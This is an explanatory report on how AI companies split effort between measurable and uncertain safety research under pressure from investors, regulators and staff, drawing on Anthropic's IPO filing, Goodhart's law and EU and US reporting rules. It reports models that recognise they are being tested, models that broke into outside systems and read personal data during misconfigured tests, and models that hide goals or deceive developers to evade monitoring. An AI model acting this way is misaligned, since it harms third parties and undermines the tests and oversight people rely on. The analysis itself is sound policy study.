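# How AI developers divide safety research effort when they must report progress

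## What is divided, and who asks for reports

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems, also do safety research, which aims to make those systems less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do) and safeguards (filters and monitors that catch misuse). The same companies sell access to their models and do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Each company must therefore decide how much of its effort to put into safety research.

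A developer also has to decide what kind of safety research to do. Measurable safety work produces results that people can count or score within one review cycle, the period after which someone judges results, such as a quarter or the time between model releases or staff appraisals. For example, before a release, a team might send the new model a fixed set of a thousand harmful requests, record how many it refuses, and compare the figure with the previous model's, all within a week. Uncertain safety research may take years, may fail, and has no agreed score for partial progress. One example is research into whether people can read a model's internal goals from its activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer while it works on an answer. Researchers could spend eighteen months on that and still not know whether they had found a goal or only a pattern that happens to accompany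 one.

A single project can include both uncertain research and measurable work. For example, researchers may not know whether they can invent a test that would catch a model hiding its intentions, but once they have the test, running it on every new model is measurable work.

### Where safety research stops

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because much work advances both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic argues in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer. By that argument, a large part of capability research has a safety purpose.

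Any figure for the share of such dual-purpose work depends on a counting rule. When Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one July week, it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability (Soni, Reuters, September 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, suggests a stricter rule that would count any work that improves capability as capability, however much it also helps safety.

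The choice of total matters as much. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, a company puts 64% of its computing into capability research, 4% into other research, 4% into classifiers that watch for misuse, and the rest into customers and idle machines. A company's safety compute share is the part of a stated total of its computing power that goes to safety research. If all the other research is safety research, this company could truthfully report a share of 4% of all its computing, about 6% of its research computing, or 8% of all its computing if the classifiers count.

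Gan (2026) gives a reason to care about the counting problem beyond bookkeeping. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator who must fix a company's division of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. In one of the main scenarios, the best fixed rule can leave the probability of catastrophe 5.90 percentage points higher than it would be under a fully informed regulator. Learning in advance whether safety work also speeds up capability would remove that gap, while learning whether safety research is weakly productive would not reduce it. These numbers depend on assumed risk levels and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a regulator would gain more from a reliable way to classify dual-purpose work than one might expect.

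### People, chips, attention and time

A developer has four things to divide. The most obvious is people, who are the main resource for some safety research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some of the research relies more on human expertise. For example, a theorist studying activations in a small model may add very little to a count of chip-hours.

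Companies compete for computing power because training, experiments and paying customers' requests all run on the same chips. In its filing, quoted by Gan, Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool", and it has told investors that customers want more than it can supply. Using chips for safety research therefore means giving up either revenue or progress on the next model. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) found that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

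Leaders' attention is harder to trace in the accounts. A research director can follow only so many projects closely, and problems in those projects tend to get fixed. Calendar time may be the scarcest of the four. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A later release date would help with that, but it's not obvious that more money would.

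### Three audiences and their calendars

A reporting audience is a group to which a company, or a team inside it, must show progress. The audiences that matter here are investors, regulators and staff.

Investors mostly think in financial quarters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* shows how quickly they can become dissatisfied with a company's results. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion in the next three months and $16.8 billion in the three after that, yet the article's biggest open question about the company's finances was why the third quarter had not been better. Investor pressure over revenue first affects how much a company spends on safety at all, and only indirectly affects which safety projects it picks.

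Regulators follow reporting dates set by law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent US state laws require developers to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they describe the risks of their models and the measures they have taken against them. Reporting could become much more frequent. Dean and Larsen suggest that every two weeks companies disclose how they divide their computing power, at first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires them to publish.

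Managers appraise researchers, typically once or twice a year, and researchers judge, on no fixed schedule, whether the company is keeping its safety promises. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. A resignation can also put pressure on a company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that the public departure of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, added to anxiety about the industry in September 2026.

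Each model release comes with test results that investors, regulators and staff can all read, and a team that misses the release has no work to include in those results.

### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

None of these audiences can observe safety directly, so they look at proxy measures. A proxy measure is a quantity that a company reports in place of safety itself, such as a refusal rate, a count of blocked accounts, or a share of computing power. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give the familiar wording in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

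As long as nobody trains the model on the thousand harmful requests, its refusal rate on them is a fair measure of how it treats harmful requests in general. If managers reward the team for a higher rate, engineers might train the model on those requests and close variants. The rate could then rise from 90% to 99% with hardly any improvement in safety, because the model would still comply when a user phrases the same request in a new way.

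How much damage Goodhart's law does depends on the kind of error in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models this as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large errors almost never occur, so the law is weak and chasing M does little harm. If very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so (technically, if the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), the law is strong, meaning that among the highest values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. Intuitively, the top scorer in a large field will mostly be the entry with the biggest error. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent and found that, when both have thin tails, this does not change the nature of the effect.

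The thick-tailed case is more worrying for safety scores, because a model can get an excellent score by recognizing that it is being tested. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that such awareness puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The resulting error could be very large in the models with the best results.

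*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways a proxy can fail. The gap between the proxy and the goal may itself matter; their relationship may change at extreme values; they may move together without one causing the other, so that changing the proxy does not affect the goal; or someone may game the proxy. The refusal rate fails because training on the listed requests changes the score but not the behavior behind it. A safety compute share is more open to gaming. Dean and Larsen warn that a company could inflate it, without explicit deception, by classifying capability work as something else or by using outside computing power that the report does not cover.

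A measure that is good for research can still make a poor target. In late 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would hold at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One difficulty is that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company at its limit could keep improving its models there without changing their loss.

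### Three claims, and a rival view

Goodhart's law concerns measures, but applied to research budgets it suggests that **reporting pressure moves effort towards measurable safety work**. A manager who has to show progress in March will tend to give the next hire, or the next block of chips, to the team that will have results by then. Establishing this claim requires showing that reporting caused measurable work to grow, not just that it grew.

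Another claim is that shorter review cycles move effort further in the same direction. This is hard to test because the length of the cycle partly determines which projects count as measurable. The same nine-month project can count as measurable under an annual review but not under a quarterly one. A fair comparison has to follow the same kinds of project under both cycles.

**Different audiences may also favor different work.** Investors might favor safeguards that prevent expensive incidents and reassure business customers, while regulators might favor the tests and documents specified by law. Staff might want the long-range research that drew many of them to the company, although a researcher with an upcoming appraisal may well prefer a paper they can finish quickly. These are guesses. If all three audiences favor the same work, the duty to report matters more than who reads the report.

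Someone could accept all of this and see no harm in it, because measurable work may be better work. Good researchers can spend years on a project with no score before anyone notices that the idea behind it was wrong, and they are badly placed to notice it themselves. If the project has a score, they can find out within two weeks and try something else. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave nine AI agents a safety research problem with a clear measure of success, the share of a performance gap that they could close. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing; two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The result comes from the company itself and concerns one problem, and closing the gap is not the same as making a deployed system safer. Still, the agents and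 the researchers could be compared this way only because the problem had a score.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was probably the main reason. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caveat that the speed-up may hold only for such tasks, which a program can grade, and not for "messy" ones. If AI agents speed up scored research but not the rest, a sensible manager would shift people towards scored research even if no investor or regulator asked for reports, which also complicates the basic claim.

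Reporting may also protect safety budgets. A company can quietly cut a program that has never had a public number attached to it, but once there is a number, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, outsiders can ask what became of it. Dean and Larsen expect that mandatory disclosure would prompt a good deal of checking inside companies, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they were not publishing something false. Their prediction is plausible, especially where a false statement carries legal liability.

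Much of the rival view is compatible with the three claims. Suppose a company starts reporting and its safety staff grows from 50 to 100, with measurable work going from 25 people to 70 and uncertain research from 25 to 30. Uncertain research gains five people, but its share of the staff falls from half to 30%, as the basic claim predicts. The serious disagreement is over whether uncertain research loses people, and whether the scores that replace it track safety well enough to make up for the loss.

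### The available evidence

No one kind of evidence can settle these questions. Companies write their filings to sell shares, and the commentator thezvi thinks that Anthropic's plays down how much the company would give up for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Laws establish what a company must report, but not what it then does with its researchers. Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. Experiments and company studies from other industries can isolate the effect of a deadline or a bonus, but the people studied do rather different work. Measurements from inside AI companies are more relevant, but *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the public information on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Outside review helps, but it has limits too. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's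 February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tests of safety scores can show that a score is a bad proxy, but not whether anyone moved staff to improve it. Individual cases do show staff moving, but usually with several possible causes. The researchers themselves are the most likely to know which cause mattered,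 but those who speak in public are a small, self-selected group, and some have already quit.

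## What AI companies tell investors about safety research

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published a version on October 26, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

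Companies can be sued over false statements in such a document, so its specific factual claims are fairly credible. The general warnings are less informative, because listing every possible risk protects a company whether or not it expects any of them to happen. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list is long even by that standard. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. The page count is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes safety. thezvi, who read the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

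### Releases pay the bills

Wang and Soni, who read the confidential draft for Reuters, report that Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said their returns were unclear. It also told investors that it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive AI talent and safety. That statement does not show what share of its budget goes to safety.

Money also may not be what limits safety research. According to thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, which was most of the money it had ever raised. Hiring 500 more safety researchers at $2 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1% of those reserves. Finding 500 such people, and chips for them, would be harder than paying them.

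Anthropic has already promised much of its future money to suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts its commitments at more than $500 billion over a decade, many parts of which it can't cancel or must pay regardless of how much computing it uses. Its income is much less certain. Most customers pay by usage, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would still owe suppliers the same amount if growth slowed, which it warned could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

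In the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and that releasing them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" is part of staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni note that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself.

Anthropic needs a finished set of tests before it can release a model, so the people who write and run those tests help bring in next quarter's revenue. This is the best reason in the filing to expect investor pressure to favor measurable safety work. An eighteen-month study of a model's activations would span several releases and wouldn't be needed for any of them. A manager who cared a great deal about the study might still move two of its researchers to testing in the month before each launch. Anthropic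 doesn't describe its managers doing this, and we can't tell from their incentives alone whether they do.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new base model by more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company used the time to strengthen its defenses against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

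A specific and costly delay is better evidence than a statement of values. But this one held up training rather than a release, and the danger was partly commercial. Someone who stole the weights could misuse the model and would also have Anthropic's most valuable product, so even an investor with no interest in safety might well have approved of the delay.

Mythos is a closer test of whether Anthropic will hold back a model it could sell. In April 2026 the company restricted access to Mythos after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with added safeguards against high-risk cyber, biological and chemical uses. WVXU's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports both decisions. Anthropic gave up sales for about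 two months, until safeguards, a measurable kind of safety work, made general release possible. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to put more people on safeguards, but no similar reason to add people to research that might produce results in 2029.

Anthropic also disclosed that a mistake in the setup of its cybersecurity tests left models connected to the internet. Four of them got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organization's system and read an individual's personal data. NDTV reports that Anthropic then suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The company was willing to pause work after an incident, but we can't infer from this how it funds research when nothing has gone wrong.

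### No figure for safety spending

Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for what Anthropic spends on safety research. Press accounts of the public version don't give one either, though they cover its other numbers in detail. For example, the Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that computing and infrastructure costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the public document confirmed Reuters' earlier reports on the company's finances. The omission therefore probably carried over from the draft. Anthropic has published its estimate that safety accounts for 6% of its research computing, but the estimate covers only one week and is separate from the company's accounts.

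Alphabet and Meta, large rivals that were already publicly traded, also warned shareholders in their annual reports for 2024 that AI could cause harm and lead to legal trouble. They reported total spending on research and development but gave no separate figure for safety.

Without a figure for spending on safety research, investors can put little direct pressure on how a company divides its research between safety and capabilities. If Anthropic halved that spending next year, shareholders reading its accounts would not notice. They also couldn't reward it for doubling the spending or complain about the expense. They can see revenue, margins and release dates, and can press the company on those.

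### Quarterly results and a daily price

As a listed company, Anthropic will report earnings every quarter, share forecasts and answer to investors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. Investors now revalue it every trading day rather than mainly when it raises money.

Reuters reported that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion shortly before its public filing, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. thezvi, going by prediction markets, put the fall after the third-quarter revenue figure at only about 4%, so the size of the reaction is uncertain. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

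Suppose Anthropic delays a model release from mid-March to the end of April because its safety team asks for six more weeks of tests. The company might lose little revenue over the year, but its first-quarter results would miss its forecast, and analysts would ask why. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure it.

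The same delay from March to April would hardly show in half-yearly reports, because both months fall in the same half. In September 2025, President Trump called for American companies to report every six months instead of every three, and Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the agency would propose a rule. Anthropic still had quarterly results to report when it came to the market. A longer reporting period would relieve some of the pressure here, but the shares would still trade every day and a rival's release would still draw customers away. Studies of other industries are a better guide than any filing to how much the reporting period matters.

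OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed its plans to go public. Other companies also put off listings that fall because of volatile markets, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to protect safety research. In the week of Anthropic's market debut, Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that more caution was warranted, but OpenAI would still be in that race if it stayed private.

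### Who can overrule the investors

Anthropic's owners have set up the company so that ordinary shareholders have little say. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission. This legally allows the board to accept a costly delay but doesn't require it to. The Los Angeles Times notes that few public benefit corporations trade on the stock market and those that do are much smaller than Anthropic, so there is little precedent.

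A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints four of the seven directors. Its shares give it this power but no claim on profits. The company's seven founders effectively choose the other three directors. They also control a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Daily Sabah reports that a majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders on these matters.

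These rules protect the founders from investors better than they protect safety decisions from the founders. WVXU explains that the seven founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them, and thezvi reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Tallarita imagines a dispute in which the trustees want to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and the founders and employees join forces to neutralize them.

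They would have financial reasons to do so. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. The founders have said they will give 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledge isn't binding. It weakens their personal motive, but they still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it would mean more money for the causes they support.

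Amodei answered these doubts at the opening bell. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, and said it would not give in to business or political pressure. He has a lot to lose by breaking such a promise in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company listed Amodei's reputation among the risks for investors.

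The pledge is hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the filing, which is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will do the rest of its proposed pacing only if the whole industry joins in. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits agreement between the trust and the founders with helping to delay Mythos, but adds that at the time "they felt they were leading the pack". The Mythos delay therefore didn't test the pledge in the hard case, where Anthropic would have to delay for several months while a competitor was ahead.

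Even if the governance works as intended, it probably does little for uncertain safety research. A trust that appoints directors can influence when a model is released, but it is unlikely to hear that a team of five has stopped trying to find hidden goals in activations. thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Directors who felt no pressure from investors would still need some way to judge progress, and since they can't observe safety directly either, they might well ask for the same scores.

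### Does the market reward safety?

Anthropic made a more optimistic argument to investors, writing in the draft that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". If that is right, investors and safety researchers want much the same thing, and having a share price is no reason to worry about a company's safety research.

The argument is plausible for some safety work. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats models going rogue as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. It would affect investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers. A safeguard that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files reduces several of these problems, and the customer can see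 that it works, or at least notice when it fails.

Customers have a much harder time seeing the results of research into hidden goals. A model without hidden goals and a model that conceals them well may do ordinary work equally well, so a customer has no reason to pay more for the first. Even the developer may learn the truth late. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. Research that prevents such an expense has financial value, but nobody outside the company would see the saving.

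Safety research also benefits people who aren't customers. During Anthropic's tests, a model broke into the system of an organization that had not paid for anything that would have made the model safer. Rivals benefit too. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. By the same reasoning, research that prevents an accident at OpenAI or Google also benefits Anthropic's shareholders, and vice versa. Because no company collects the full value of what it discovers, each has a reason to do less research than would be best for all of them.

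The market gives companies the least incentive to reduce the largest risks. thezvi remarks that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade above 10%. Suppose a share will be worth $200 and a bond $100 if there is no such catastrophe, and both will be worth nothing if there is. Whatever the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of the share is twice that of the bond. If research cut that chance from 10% to 5%, the expected value of the share would rise from $180 to $190 and that of the bond from $90 to $95. Everything else the investor might own would gain value in the same proportion. Shareholders would be better off, along with everyone else, but the company that did the research would gain no advantage over one that did none.

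Anthropic's sales don't show whether customers pay for safety. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and then to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while the company presented itself as the careful one. But Daily Sabah attributes this rise to an early focus on coding, and thezvi links slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' and to data retention problems with one of the models. These explanations suggest that customers respond mainly to how useful the models are. Finding out whether they also pay for safety would require something like seeing which customers cut their spending after a serious incident that left the model's abilities unchanged.

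The share sale is weak evidence in the same way. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems, and about three weeks later it raised a record $81.3 billion. Investors may not have minded much, or they may have thought its rivals were worse and less open about it. If they thought its rivals were worse, the market did reward safety, or at least candor.

A share price reflects expected profits over many years, so a five-year safety research program can in principle raise it today if investors think the program will prevent an expensive failure. But to value the program, investors would need to know how large it is and what it has found so far, and Anthropic's accounts don't include even the total spent on safety.

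Safety research with uncertain results may be more likely to benefit a company through hiring. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the founders present their devotion to the company's mission as a competitive advantage that helps attract talented people. They also warn that competitive pressure, senior departures or rapid growth could pull the company away from its mission and damage its culture. If researchers choose Anthropic partly because it funds work that no customer would notice, cutting that work would make hiring harder. The people best able to notice such a cut now own $232 billion of the company's shares.

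## What regulators and safety policies require companies to report

Shareholders cannot see how much safety research a company does, but regulators can demand documents that shareholders never get. The rules that matter most for companies building the most capable models are a European code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Regulators presume that companies following a voluntary code comply with the Act, so signatories have less paperwork than companies that prove compliance some other way, as CSET explains. The independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety and security chapter assumed its rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according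 to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company gives the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market. The company must justify why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include every test result relevant to those risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. For each relevant test, it must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to hide a badly designed test behind a good average score.

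The company must update the report when something undermines the justification, such as a serious incident. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. A company that launches a new flagship every three or four months will therefore write most of its reports because of launches rather than the six-month deadline.

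Signatories also maintain a safety framework, which describes how they assess risks and what they will do at each level of risk. They review it at least once a year. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company) and ten days for a death. They must also submit a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

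### Three American states

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a transparency report with each new model. This report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophe here means roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

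SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The public doesn't see these summaries. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

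New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and the final version follows California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws could still diverge, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists some differences from California's law: companies must report critical incidents within 72 hours, file a statement with their contact details and ownership, and pay a share of the department's cost of administering those statements.

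Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), companies will send summaries of risks from internal use to the state's emergency management agency. They will also report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring companies to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law as passed only requires companies to describe how they use third parties.

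| Rules | What a company reports | To whom | How often | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model Report, safety framework, serious incidents | AI Office | Report at launch, then at least every six months for top models; framework reviewed yearly; first incident report within 2 to 15 days | Full test results with samples; descriptions of process; plans for the next six months |
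| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, risks from internal use, critical incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework reviewed yearly; report at each launch; internal use every three months by default; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | Summaries of assessments and results; descriptions of process |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework and transparency duties close to California's, ownership statement, critical incidents | The public; Department of Financial Services | Statement before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state; incidents within 72 hours | Much as in California |
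| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, transparency report, risks from internal use, critical incidents, audit | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Framework reviewed yearly; regular summaries; incidents within 72 or 24 hours; yearly audit from 2028 | As in California, plus an independent check of compliance |

### What work the duties create

Most of these duties concern a particular model at a particular date. A company can meet them by testing the model and writing up the results. A researcher who has spent a year trying to find hidden goals in a model's activations, and doesn't yet know whether the method works, has nothing to put in a Model Report.

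The European code favors measurable work. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define risk levels that are "measurable" and based on what models can do. A company that worries about hidden goals in its models but can't test for them would have to base its levels on something it can test, such as how often a model completes a forbidden task without a monitor noticing. That's a reasonable measure, but the company might then assign its next hire to improving the test instead of studying hidden goals.

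Some parts of the code do push companies towards less predictable work. Tests must be at least "state-of-the-art" and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior, and companies must use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. As those techniques improve, every signatory has to keep up. But a company can do so by copying a rival's published method, which takes less work than inventing one. A company that invents a much better test method may also have to update its existing Model Reports, because the code gives such an improvement as an example of a reason for an update.

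Incident reporting gives companies a similar reason not to look too closely for problems. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company has 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. If company A has good interpretability tools and company B has none, A may have several incidents to report while B truthfully reports zero. A regulator who treated a low count as a sign of safety would reward B for doing less research.

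The rules on internal use are more clearly helpful. Companies test models before selling them partly because customers and journalists will find the faults, but nobody outside will find the faults of a model that only the company's staff use, even if it writes much of the code for the next model. The reports that California and Illinois require could give companies a reason to assess the risks of internal use, since the market gives them none. But California's law requires a summary of any assessment the company makes, and lets the company set out in its own framework how it assesses those risks.

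Companies must also report plans and forecasts, but not very far ahead. In a Model Report, a company must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it intends to add. In its framework, it must estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. A company could mention an eighteen-month study in either document, but it wouldn't have to, and the AI Office would have no particular reason to ask about the study if the company left it out of the next version.

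### No minimum for safety research

The European code comes closest to regulating how a company divides its effort. It requires senior management to oversee the allocation of "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing risk. The code gives no number or percentage for any of these.

The code is much more specific about testing. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff, computing and engineering support, and enough time, which the code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases. The company must also describe in its Model Report the resources it gave those teams. The AI Office will therefore learn more about resources for testing than for any other kind of safety research, so a company that wants to impress the office has a reason to strengthen its testing team first.

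California's reporting rules require no minimum spending, staff or computing power for safety research. New York and Illinois use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European code's preamble says the chapter should encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety, but the commitments don't specify how much companies must do.

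Others have proposed minimums. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, and a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. Dual-purpose work would make such a rule difficult to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they can't as easily tell what the training is for. Even a rule that companies couldn't evade might do little to support research with uncertain results, since a company could meet the whole minimum by running more tests.

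### Voluntary policies

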